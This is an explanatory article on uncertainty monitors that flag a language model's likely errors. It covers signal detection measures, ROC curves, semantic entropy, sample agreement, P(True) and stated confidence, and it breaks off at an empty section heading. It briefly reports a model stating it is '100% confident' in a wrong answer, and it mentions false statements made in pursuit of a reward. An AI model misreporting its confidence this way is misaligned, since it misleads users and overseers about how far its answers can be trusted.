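# When a language model's uncertainty fails to reveal its errors

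## What an uncertainty monitor is and how its decisions are scored

An uncertainty monitor is a rule that flags a language model's answer as probably wrong when a measure of the model's own uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers often cannot find the errors from the text alone. The monitor uses information that readers rarely see, namely how the model spread its probability over the answers it might have given. It accepts an answer if nearly all the probability went to that answer, and flags it if the probability was split among several. The people who run the system decide what happens after a flag. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) surveys the methods and illustrates four options. The system can decline to answer, revise an answer that its source material may not support, ask the user to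 clarify the question, or go back over its reasoning.

Monitors pass some wrong answers and flag some correct ones, and a single figure for a monitor's overall performance doesn't show which of these errors it made or why. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed for judgments on noisy evidence, separates how much information the uncertainty score carries about error from where the operator has set the threshold for flagging an answer.

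### Where the spread comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Suppose there are only three tokens, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution, raising the top token's probability to 0.87, while a temperature of 2 flattens it, lowering that probability to 0.51.

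The system must then pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling, the common alternative, draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the system appends the token to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Under sampling, a different token near the start can change everything after it, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the choice greedy and should end the variation, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still do not return identical output.

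Given the same instructions, a model can answer a question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives a medical example in which a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect.

A monitor reduces this spread to one number per answer, the uncertainty score. It can compute the score from the token probabilities, from the disagreement among repeated answers, or from the confidence that the model states in words. All three are forms of output uncertainty, because they use only the model's output. A crude monitor could ask the question ten times and take the share of answers that differ from the most common one. Ten identical answers would score 0, and a six-to-four split would score 0.4. The monitor would need to treat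 different strings such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" as the same answer. Semantic entropy, for example, does this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

### Two distributions and a threshold

To test whether an uncertainty score is useful, an evaluator runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each response right or wrong, and computes its score. The evaluator then plots the distributions of scores for wrong and correct answers on the same axis. If the score is informative, the distribution for wrong answers lies further towards high uncertainty. The two distributions nearly always overlap, because some correct answers have high uncertainty scores and some wrong answers have low ones. The threshold is a vertical line on this plot, and the monitor flags every answer on the high-uncertainty side. The operator can move the line without changing either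 distribution.

This picture dates from the 1950s, when researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors (Acoustics Today, 2021). Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to human perception, where the "signal" might be a faint tone and the "noise" its absence. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the standard reference. The theory requires only two states of the world and graded evidence for telling them apart, so it spread easily to other fields. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses.

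Here the signal is a wrong answer, because that is what the monitor is meant to detect. A flag on a wrong answer is a hit, a wrong answer without a flag is a miss, and a flag on a correct answer is a false alarm. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses the same convention, coding an incorrect response as 1 and a correct one as 0.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The monitor flags 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the correct ones.

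| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 (hits) | 80 (misses) | 200 |
| Correct answers | 80 (false alarms) | 720 | 800 |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, 120 out of 200, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct answers that it flags, 80 out of 800, or 0.10. The monitor also misses 80 wrong answers here, the same as the number of false alarms, but the miss rate is 0.40, four times the false-alarm rate, because there are four times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

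Any mistakes in marking the answers carry over into all of these figures. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* counts an answer as correct only if a separate language-inference model finds that the answer and the reference answer imply each other. Other studies match strings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) matched answers against lists of accepted aliases, and a human check of 1,200 of those gradings put the missed-match rate at 30.1%, where a missed match is a correct answer that the automatic marking counted as wrong. If an evaluator uses such labels, a monitor that doesn't flag one of these correct answers is scored as having missed an error.

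### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

The share of decisions that the monitor got right, 840 out of 1,000 or 84%, is a poor summary of the table. A monitor that never flags anything would score 80%, because it would be right about all 800 correct answers, yet it would catch no errors. The share also changes when the operator changes the threshold.

Signal detection theory replaces it with two numbers. Both use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on a normal distribution, or bell curve. Positions are measured in standard deviations from the middle, and z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. A tenth lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.10) = −1.28. The function Φ does the reverse and converts a position back into a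 proportion.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.253 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.53

and the criterion, the position of the threshold, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = −½(0.253 − 1.282) ≈ 0.51

A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average score of the correct answers. A hit rate of 60% means that it is 0.25 standard deviations below the average score of the wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, d′, is therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 standard deviations. A score with no information about error has a d′ of 0. The criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages. That midpoint is 0.77 above the correct-answer average, so c is 1.28 − 0.77 = 0.51. A positive c means that the monitor is conservative and flags only on strong evidence, while a negative c means that it flags readily.

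Now let the operator slide the threshold. With d′ fixed, the hit rate that goes with any false-alarm rate follows from H = Φ(z(F) + d′), the equation that *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives for two normal distributions of equal spread. For the example it yields these settings:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average correct answer | Wrong answers flagged (of 200) | Correct answers flagged (of 800) | d′ | c | Decisions right |
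|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 91 | 40 | 1.53 | 0.88 | 85% |
| 1.28 | 120 | 80 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.84 | 151 | 160 | 1.53 | 0.07 | 79% |
| 0.52 | 169 | 240 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 73% |

Every row uses the same score on the same answers, and only the threshold changes. The monitor in the bottom row catches nearly twice as many errors as the one in the top row, but it has no more information about them. Someone who compared the rows by the last column would wrongly conclude that the monitor gets steadily worse.

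People make this mistake about each other too. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people taking a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones, while the other has rates of 98% and 50%. They answer 84% and 74% of the items correctly, but both have a d′ of about 2, so their memories are equally good and the second person is just readier to answer "old". The distinction matters because a change in criterion and a loss of discrimination need different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty. The remedies based on this diagnosis would not work if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

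Language models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models know when to call an external tool. A hit here is a call that was warranted. On one benchmark, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, were about equally good at telling examples that warranted a call from those that did not, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But they had opposite criteria. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

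Changing a model's temperature creates a new detection problem because it alters which answers the model gives, whereas a threshold is applied to answers that already exist. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities while leaving the raw scores alone. Cacioli tested whether it acts as a threshold on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters over 168,000 trials, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence. The criterion shifted with temperature, but so did the answers and the separation between correct and wrong ones. One model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0.

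Cacioli also treats a *correct* answer as the signal, which is common in work on confidence. Results in that form need converting before they can be compared with those here. In the example, accepting a correct answer would become the hit, at a rate of 0.90, and accepting a wrong one the false alarm, at 0.40. The formulas then give the same d′ of 1.53, but c changes from 0.51, a bias against flagging, to −0.51, which is the same bias expressed as one toward accepting.

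The value of d′ stays constant as the threshold moves only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal spread is the more doubtful assumption, and Cacioli found unequal spreads in every condition tested. These assumptions can't be checked from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. The formula also gives no finite value when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because no finite point on a bell curve has none or all of the curve to its left. A common correction is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the total of wrong answers and the total of correct ones, before computing the rates. This changes almost nothing when the counts are as large as those in the example.

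### The ROC curve and the area under it

An evaluator can show a monitor's performance at every threshold with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve rises, steeply at first if the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers. In the example, the hit rate is 0.46 at a false-alarm rate of 0.05, 0.60 at 0.10, 0.76 at 0.20 and 0.84 at 0.30. The curve ends in the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. A score unrelated to correctness produces a straight diagonal, because each drop in the threshold flags the same share of wrong and correct answers. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor to another point on the same curve,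 so bringing the curve closer to the top left corner requires a more informative score.

The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists, crediting the underlying result to Green and Swets, and stressed that it assumes nothing about the shape of the two distributions. In their example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. That makes 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. Scoring a pair 1 when the abnormal scan had the higher rating and ½ for a tie gives a total of 2,642. Dividing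 that by 2,958 gives 0.893, which equals the area under the curve drawn with straight lines between the points.

If both distributions are normal with equal variance, the area follows from d′ alone:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

The √2 comes from pairing a random wrong answer with a random correct one. The wrong answer's score minus the correct answer's score averages d′, and because the two scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore Φ(d′/√2). For the example this is Φ(1.085), or about 0.86. The 200 wrong answers and 800 correct ones form 160,000 pairs, and the wrong answer would have the higher score in about 138,000 of them. Inverting the formula gives d′ = √2·z(AUROC), which *Represented but misread* (2026) uses to express in d′ how well language models tell AI-written texts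 from human ones.

The 0.86 depends considerably on assuming bell curves. One threshold gives only one point on the ROC curve, and joining that point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.75. The other 0.11 comes from using the bell curves to fill in the rest of the ROC curve, which nobody has measured. Evaluators who have the individual scores don't need this assumption and can count pairs, as Hanley and McNeil did.

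AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. When a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### How a monitor misses an error

The example monitor missed 80 wrong answers for different reasons. Some had scores just under the threshold. If the operator lowered the threshold to the halfway point between the two averages, the monitor would flag 156 wrong answers instead of 120, and 177 correct ones instead of 80. The 36 additional errors had raised the score, but not enough to reach the original threshold. Whether to lower it depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless flag.

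Lowering the threshold further makes the trade-off much worse. To catch 190 of the 200 errors, the monitor would have to flag about 435 of the 800 correct answers. About 12 of the wrong answers have scores below that of the average correct answer, so the score gave practically no warning about them. That estimate assumes the scores for right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and a real model can produce many more such errors.

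A monitor that measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning misses errors that the model makes consistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates arbitrary errors like the sotorasib one, which change from run to run, from consistent errors the model learned from erroneous data such as common misconceptions. Repeated sampling exposes the arbitrary errors, but the consistent ones look like knowledge. Liang and colleagues show a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so the spread over meanings was low. Token probabilities can miss errors too. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describe how a model may commit early to an incorrect concept and then continue fluently, with each following token highly predictable.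 Its entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, can then look almost identical to that of a correct answer.

Srey and colleagues put a limit on what any threshold can do with such a score. Let I be the mutual information between the score and correctness, that is, how much knowing the score reduces one's uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and let p be the share of correct answers. Then

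|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

With 80% of answers correct, as in the example, and mutual information of 0.001 (in natural-log units), AUROC must lie between 0.44 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Srey and colleagues found that, for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-4B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 0.34 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones, so lowering the threshold on PopQA would flag correct answers faster than errors. They raised the PopQA figure to 0.63 by training a small network, on answers already marked right or wrong, to convert the raw score into a probability of correctness. This worked because a reversed score still contains information about which answers are wrong. No conversion can help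 detect errors if the score contains no such information.

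## Choosing an uncertainty score

An operator can move the threshold at any time, but the choice of score limits what any threshold can achieve. Scores also differ in the computation and access they need. Some use only the answer the user will see, while others need ten or twenty more answers to the same question. Some require token probabilities, which commercial services do not always return. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) adds to the three forms of output uncertainty a fourth family of scores, which uses the model's internal workings. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, also use these workings.

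### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest score uses the probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens N gives the length-normalised log-probability, and reversing the sign makes higher values mean more uncertainty:

U = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(s_i | s_<i, x)

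Here x is the question, s_i is the i-th token of the answer and s_<i is the tokens before it. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.5 has a total probability of 0.34 and a score of 0.27. Without dividing by the number of tokens, long answers would look uncertain just because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* notes that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

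An average can hide a single low-probability token. In a twenty-token sentence, nineteen tokens might have a probability of 0.99 and a person's name 0.2. The sentence's average −log p is then 0.09, lower than the 0.11 of a sentence whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9, although the name is the most likely place for an error. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) also tested the highest −log p in each sentence in *SelfCheckGPT*, which would be 1.61 for the sentence with the name and 0.11 for the other.

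Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each step instead of the probability of the token that the model chose:

H_j = −Σ_v p_j(v) log p_j(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the score for an answer is usually the average of H_j over its tokens. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. The distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the softmax example has an entropy of 0.83 nats, and a distribution with all the probability on one token has an entropy of 0. Entropy can be low even when the sampled token has a high negative log-probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.11, but if one of the unlikely tokens is sampled, its negative log-probability is 4.6.

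Computing the exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but commercial services return only the top few. Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, reported that OpenAI's limit was 20 at the time. To see how much probability a short list leaves out, they examined 180,000 tokens from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. At the median token, all candidates outside the ten most likely had less than 0.01% of the probability combined. A list of five may be too short. Manakul and colleagues, who had only five probabilities per token from GPT-3, found that entropy did slightly worse than log-probability and suspected that the short list was the reason. Moslonka and colleagues also point out that services typically compute the returned probabilities at a temperature of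 1, whatever temperature the operator chose for sampling, so a low sampling temperature doesn't lower the score.

Token scores combine doubt about a fact with doubt about how to phrase it. A model may put nearly all its probability on Paris being the capital of France but split that probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this within a single answer by adding the probabilities of candidate tokens with similar meanings. It is more common to sample several answers and compare their meanings.

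### Scores from repeated answers

Manakul and colleagues designed their method for services that return only text. The model writes a passage, then writes N more from the same prompt. For each sentence in the original, a judging model decides whether each of the other passages supports it. The score is

S = (1/N) Σ_n x_n

where x_n is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judging model gives no usable verdict. A sentence that only five of twenty passages support would score 0.75. The authors also tried cheaper comparisons, such as looking for words that rarely appear in the other passages.

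They tested these scores on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, in which human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly wrong. They measured each score by the area under its precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong. A random score would get 73 out of 100. GPT-3's average log-probability got 83, the log-probability of each sentence's least likely token got 88, and agreement with twenty samples got 93. Log-probabilities from another model, LLaMA, which could be used when a model's own are unavailable, got about 75, hardly better than chance.

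Semantic entropy is a more formal way to compare samples. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and the version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* has four steps.

1. Sample. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0 the samples would all be the same and the score would carry no information.
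2. Group. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. Another language model makes this judgment with the question in view, because "Paris" says nothing about France on its own. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of every existing group.
3. Add. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, rescaled so that all the groups add up to one.
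4. Take the entropy. With P(c) as the probability of group c, the score is SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c).

If the service returns no probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group as P(c). Suppose ten samples split 6/3/1 among three meanings. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

Ten samples score 0 if they all have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum, if each has a different meaning. Besides generating the ten samples, the method needs 18 entailment judgments when all the samples agree and up to 90 when no two do.

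The grouping step can separate answers that agree and merge answers that conflict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. In an example from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), ten samples answered when McDonald's sold its millionth burger, and the method grouped two answers of 1955 with one of 1954.

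Their appendix also shows how a wrong answer can get the lowest possible score. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", a Llama 3.1 model treated "a third" as the number 3 and answered 6 instead of two-thirds. Six of the ten samples made the same mistake and reached 6. The other four broke off before reaching a result, and at least one of those had begun correctly by writing a third as 1/3. The method put all ten in one group, so semantic entropy was 0. Faulty grouping partly explains this score, since putting each unfinished answer in its own group would have raised it to 1.23. But if all ten samples had finished and reached 6, the score would have been 0 even with perfect grouping.

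Another case in the same appendix shows that semantic entropy is a property of the question, so it can miss an error in the particular answer a monitor has to judge. The question asked which substance chemists were trying to synthesise when they discovered the dye mauveine. All ten samples correctly said quinine, so the entropy was 0, but the answer under evaluation, which the model generated separately at a temperature of 0.1, was "Quinoline". Of the five zero-entropy "hallucinations" that Ji and colleagues print, these two were real errors and the other three resulted from faulty marking.

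### The study behind the method's wide use

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these questions, because otherwise the models made too few errors to study. GPT-4 marked the answers against reference answers.

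Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy, which doesn't require token probabilities, did about as well as the full one.

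A second experiment extended the method to paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and the researchers split them into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. This average separated false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was true.

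The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors like the sotorasib one, which the paper calls confabulations. It is not meant to detect learned misconceptions, false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. But the evaluation counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause, so the paper treats 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. For an operator who wants to catch all errors, 0.790 is the measured performance rather than a lower bound.

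People can easily overlook that restriction as the method spreads. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate in clinical workflows" and explains that answers are more trustworthy when the samples agree. But a model that had learned an outdated dose would repeat it in every sample, and the answer would pass the gate.

### Asking the model

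A model can also judge its own answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer a question, then showed them the question and their own answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to option A, and the uncertainty score is 1 − P(True), or P(False). This takes one short extra query. If the service doesn't return the probability, the operator can ask for a verdict several times and use the share of "yes" answers instead, as the *Nature* study did with GPT-4, asking ten times per claim.

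Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding graded examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments considerably on short-answer tasks, but less on code and mathematics. The samples give P(True) some of the same information as sample agreement. Larger models were better at judging their own answers, but models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from small models, because small models' errors are less plausible.

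The same researchers trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer, from the question alone. This training requires questions with known answers. Trained on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding story-completion questions and other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

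Asking a model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage requires only its text output, but models tend to produce round numbers, so many answers receive the same score. The model generates the stated figure as more text, and ordinary next-token generation does not force that figure to match the probabilities used to generate the answer. In an example from Shorinwa and colleagues, a model outputs a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, followed by a statement that it is "100% confident".

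Ji and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across a model's answers to the same question. They asked models to hedge when uncertain and had a second model rate how decisive each answer sounded. In the examples they gave the second model, an answer that began with "I think" was rated 0.8 and a refusal 0. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation between stated uncertainty and semantic entropy was 0.59 on trivia questions but only 0.05 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

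Neither score was consistently better at finding false claims. Across three models and three question sets, stated uncertainty had the higher AUROC in five cases and semantic entropy in four. The widest gap was on PopQA with Qwen2.5-7B, where stated uncertainty reached 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.53. Combining the scores worked better than using either alone in eight of the nine cases. These figures are not directly comparable with those of the *Nature* study, because here a refusal to answer did not count as an error and a small classifier learned from labelled answers how to use each score. For example, it could learn that an answer without hedging was more likely to be a false claim than a refusal was.

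Readers also judge a model's confidence from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. People's confidence was generally worse calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers selected the type of explanation according to the model's confidence. The models' ordinary explanations had left out information about reliability that the models' own confidence contained. A monitor that uses only the wording of an answer misses the same information.

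### Cost, access and performance

| Score | Work beyond the answer itself | What the service must return |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | None | Probability of each token in the answer |
| Token entropy | None | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step |
| Sample agreement | About 10 to 20 more answers, plus comparisons | Text |
| Semantic entropy | About 10 more answers, plus entailment judgments | Token probabilities, or text for the discrete version |
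| P(True) | One short query, sometimes with sampled answers | Probability of "True", or text from repeated queries |
| Stated confidence | A request for a confidence level | Text |

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, compared several of these scores on four sets of questions, with ten samples per question. The average AUROCs were:

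| Model | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | P(False) | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.678 | 0.616 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.750 | 0.747 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.637 |

Length-normalised entropy uses token probabilities to measure how spread out the samples are, without grouping them by meaning. On life-science questions with the smaller Llama model, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while semantic entropy reached 0.84. The paper's own score, which measures how much the model's internal activations vary across samples, beat semantic entropy by 0.005 or less on average.

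The ranking agrees with the *Nature* study, but it comes from the same generation of small models, now about three years old. Wang and colleagues also marked an answer as correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference, so correct answers in unusual wording could be marked wrong. From the 7- to the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, P(False) improved by 0.05 while semantic entropy fell by 0.01. The *Nature* study likewise found that the model's own judgment improved with size and might become more competitive. Semantic entropy's lead of about 0.09 in that study may not hold for current models, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison on their own model and questions.

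### The inference from spread to error

All of these scores treat spread-out probability as a sign of error, on the reasoning that a model puts most of its probability on an answer it has learned and otherwise spreads it over several candidates. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, a model that has often read about Lionel Messi should give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a" and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are plausible, so the distribution is flat and whichever word the model draws will probably be false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies the same reasoning to whole answers, where a model that lacks the knowledge gives incompatible responses from one sample to the next.

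Missing knowledge often makes a model's answers vary, which makes spread a useful signal, but there are clear exceptions. In the division example, all the samples that finished shared the same misreading of the question. A model can also decline to answer every time. Ji and colleagues asked a model which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding, and it answered in all ten samples that it had no information, for a semantic entropy of 0. That response is harmless, but ten confident answers with the same meaning would get the same score. The *Nature* study worked around this in its biography experiment by setting uncertainty to the maximum whenever more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

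A model's answers can vary even when it isn't missing any knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that drew evenly from all 74 such integers would always be right, yet its entropy over meanings would be 4.30 nats, far above that of a model unsure which of two answers is right.

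Even when spread does reflect ignorance, the answer may be right. Suppose the 6/3/1 split matches each answer's chance of being correct, so the most common answer is right 60% of the time. A monitor that flagged such answers would flag more correct answers than errors. The accuracy that a given spread implies depends on calibration.

A small sample can also miss some of a model's uncertainty, because ten identical answers do not establish that the model's distribution is concentrated on that answer. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all give that answer 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The discrete score is then 0, the same as for a model that never gives any other answer.

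### Whether consistency can stand in for correctness

A monitor that passes an answer relies on the inference that concentrated probability indicates a correct answer. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a basic mistake. In their view, the mainstream scores are all forms of unsupervised clustering, which sorts data into groups without being given the correct groups. Measures of clustering quality can show that a group is tight and well separated from the others, but not that it corresponds to anything real. Similarly, ten answers in one group show that the model is stable, but all ten may be wrong.

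Semantic entropy fits this description exactly, since grouping is one of its steps. Graph-based scores fit it nearly as well. They rate the similarity of every pair of sampled answers, treat the answers as points joined by links of that strength, and compute

U = Σ_k max(0, 1 − λ_k)

where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links, the normalised graph Laplacian. If similarities are all either 0 or 1, U equals the number of separate meanings, so a 6/3/1 split scores 3, as does a 4/3/3 split. Intermediate similarities give a continuous estimate of that number, which avoids the need to put each answer firmly in one group.

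The case for P(True) is weaker. Chen and colleagues say that it partitions the model's internal space into regions of high and low confidence, and they show a plot in which the activations for high and low P(True) form separate clusters. But the model computes P(True) from those activations, so we should expect some separation whether or not the score tracks the truth. They don't apply the clustering claim to token entropy, log-probability, or classifiers trained on correctness labels, but they do extend their broader criticism, that confident errors go undetected, to every score without a link to external facts.

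One of their own results suggests that the scores have less in common than their argument implies. Using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a multiple-choice science set, they compared the 10% of questions that each score ranked as most uncertain. The lists for semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of their questions (a Jaccard index of 0.080), while two unrelated scores would share 10% on average. Semantic entropy and the graph-based score shared only about 24%, although both compare the meanings of sampled answers. If every score measured the same internal consistency well, the overlap should be much greater. An operator's choice of score therefore largely determines which answers the monitor flags.

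Consistency does predict correctness on many tasks, which is the obvious objection to the clustering argument. The AUROC of 0.79 measures how well the scores separate answers that GPT-4 marked correct from those it marked incorrect, using reference answers, and a score with no information about correctness could not reach it. Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that such averages are dominated by easy cases, in which the model is either right and consistent or wrong and visibly unsure, and that the consistent errors matter most.

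An uncertainty score can do well on average and still miss many errors. Suppose a score ranks 60% of wrong answers above every correct one, while the other 40% have the same distribution of scores as correct answers. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, close to the published figure for semantic entropy, yet it can't help a monitor distinguish that 40% from correct answers. The published average is compatible with such a split but doesn't show whether real errors divide this sharply. So the argument establishes that agreement cannot guarantee a correct answer, but its stronger claim, that current methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality", goes beyond the evidence.

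To test what agreement between samples misses, Manakul and colleagues replaced the model's own samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article and kept the same judging prompt. The two did about equally well at finding all the wrong sentences, with the samples scoring 93.4 and the article 93.6. The researchers then excluded passages that were entirely false and looked for wholly false sentences among the rest. On that harder task, where a random score would get 30, the samples got 53 and the article 65.

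## Measuring how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones

An operator can use a short calculation to measure how well a chosen score works on their own model and questions. When the results are wrong, the cause is usually how the answers were marked or how the evaluator processed the scores before the calculation.

### Running the test

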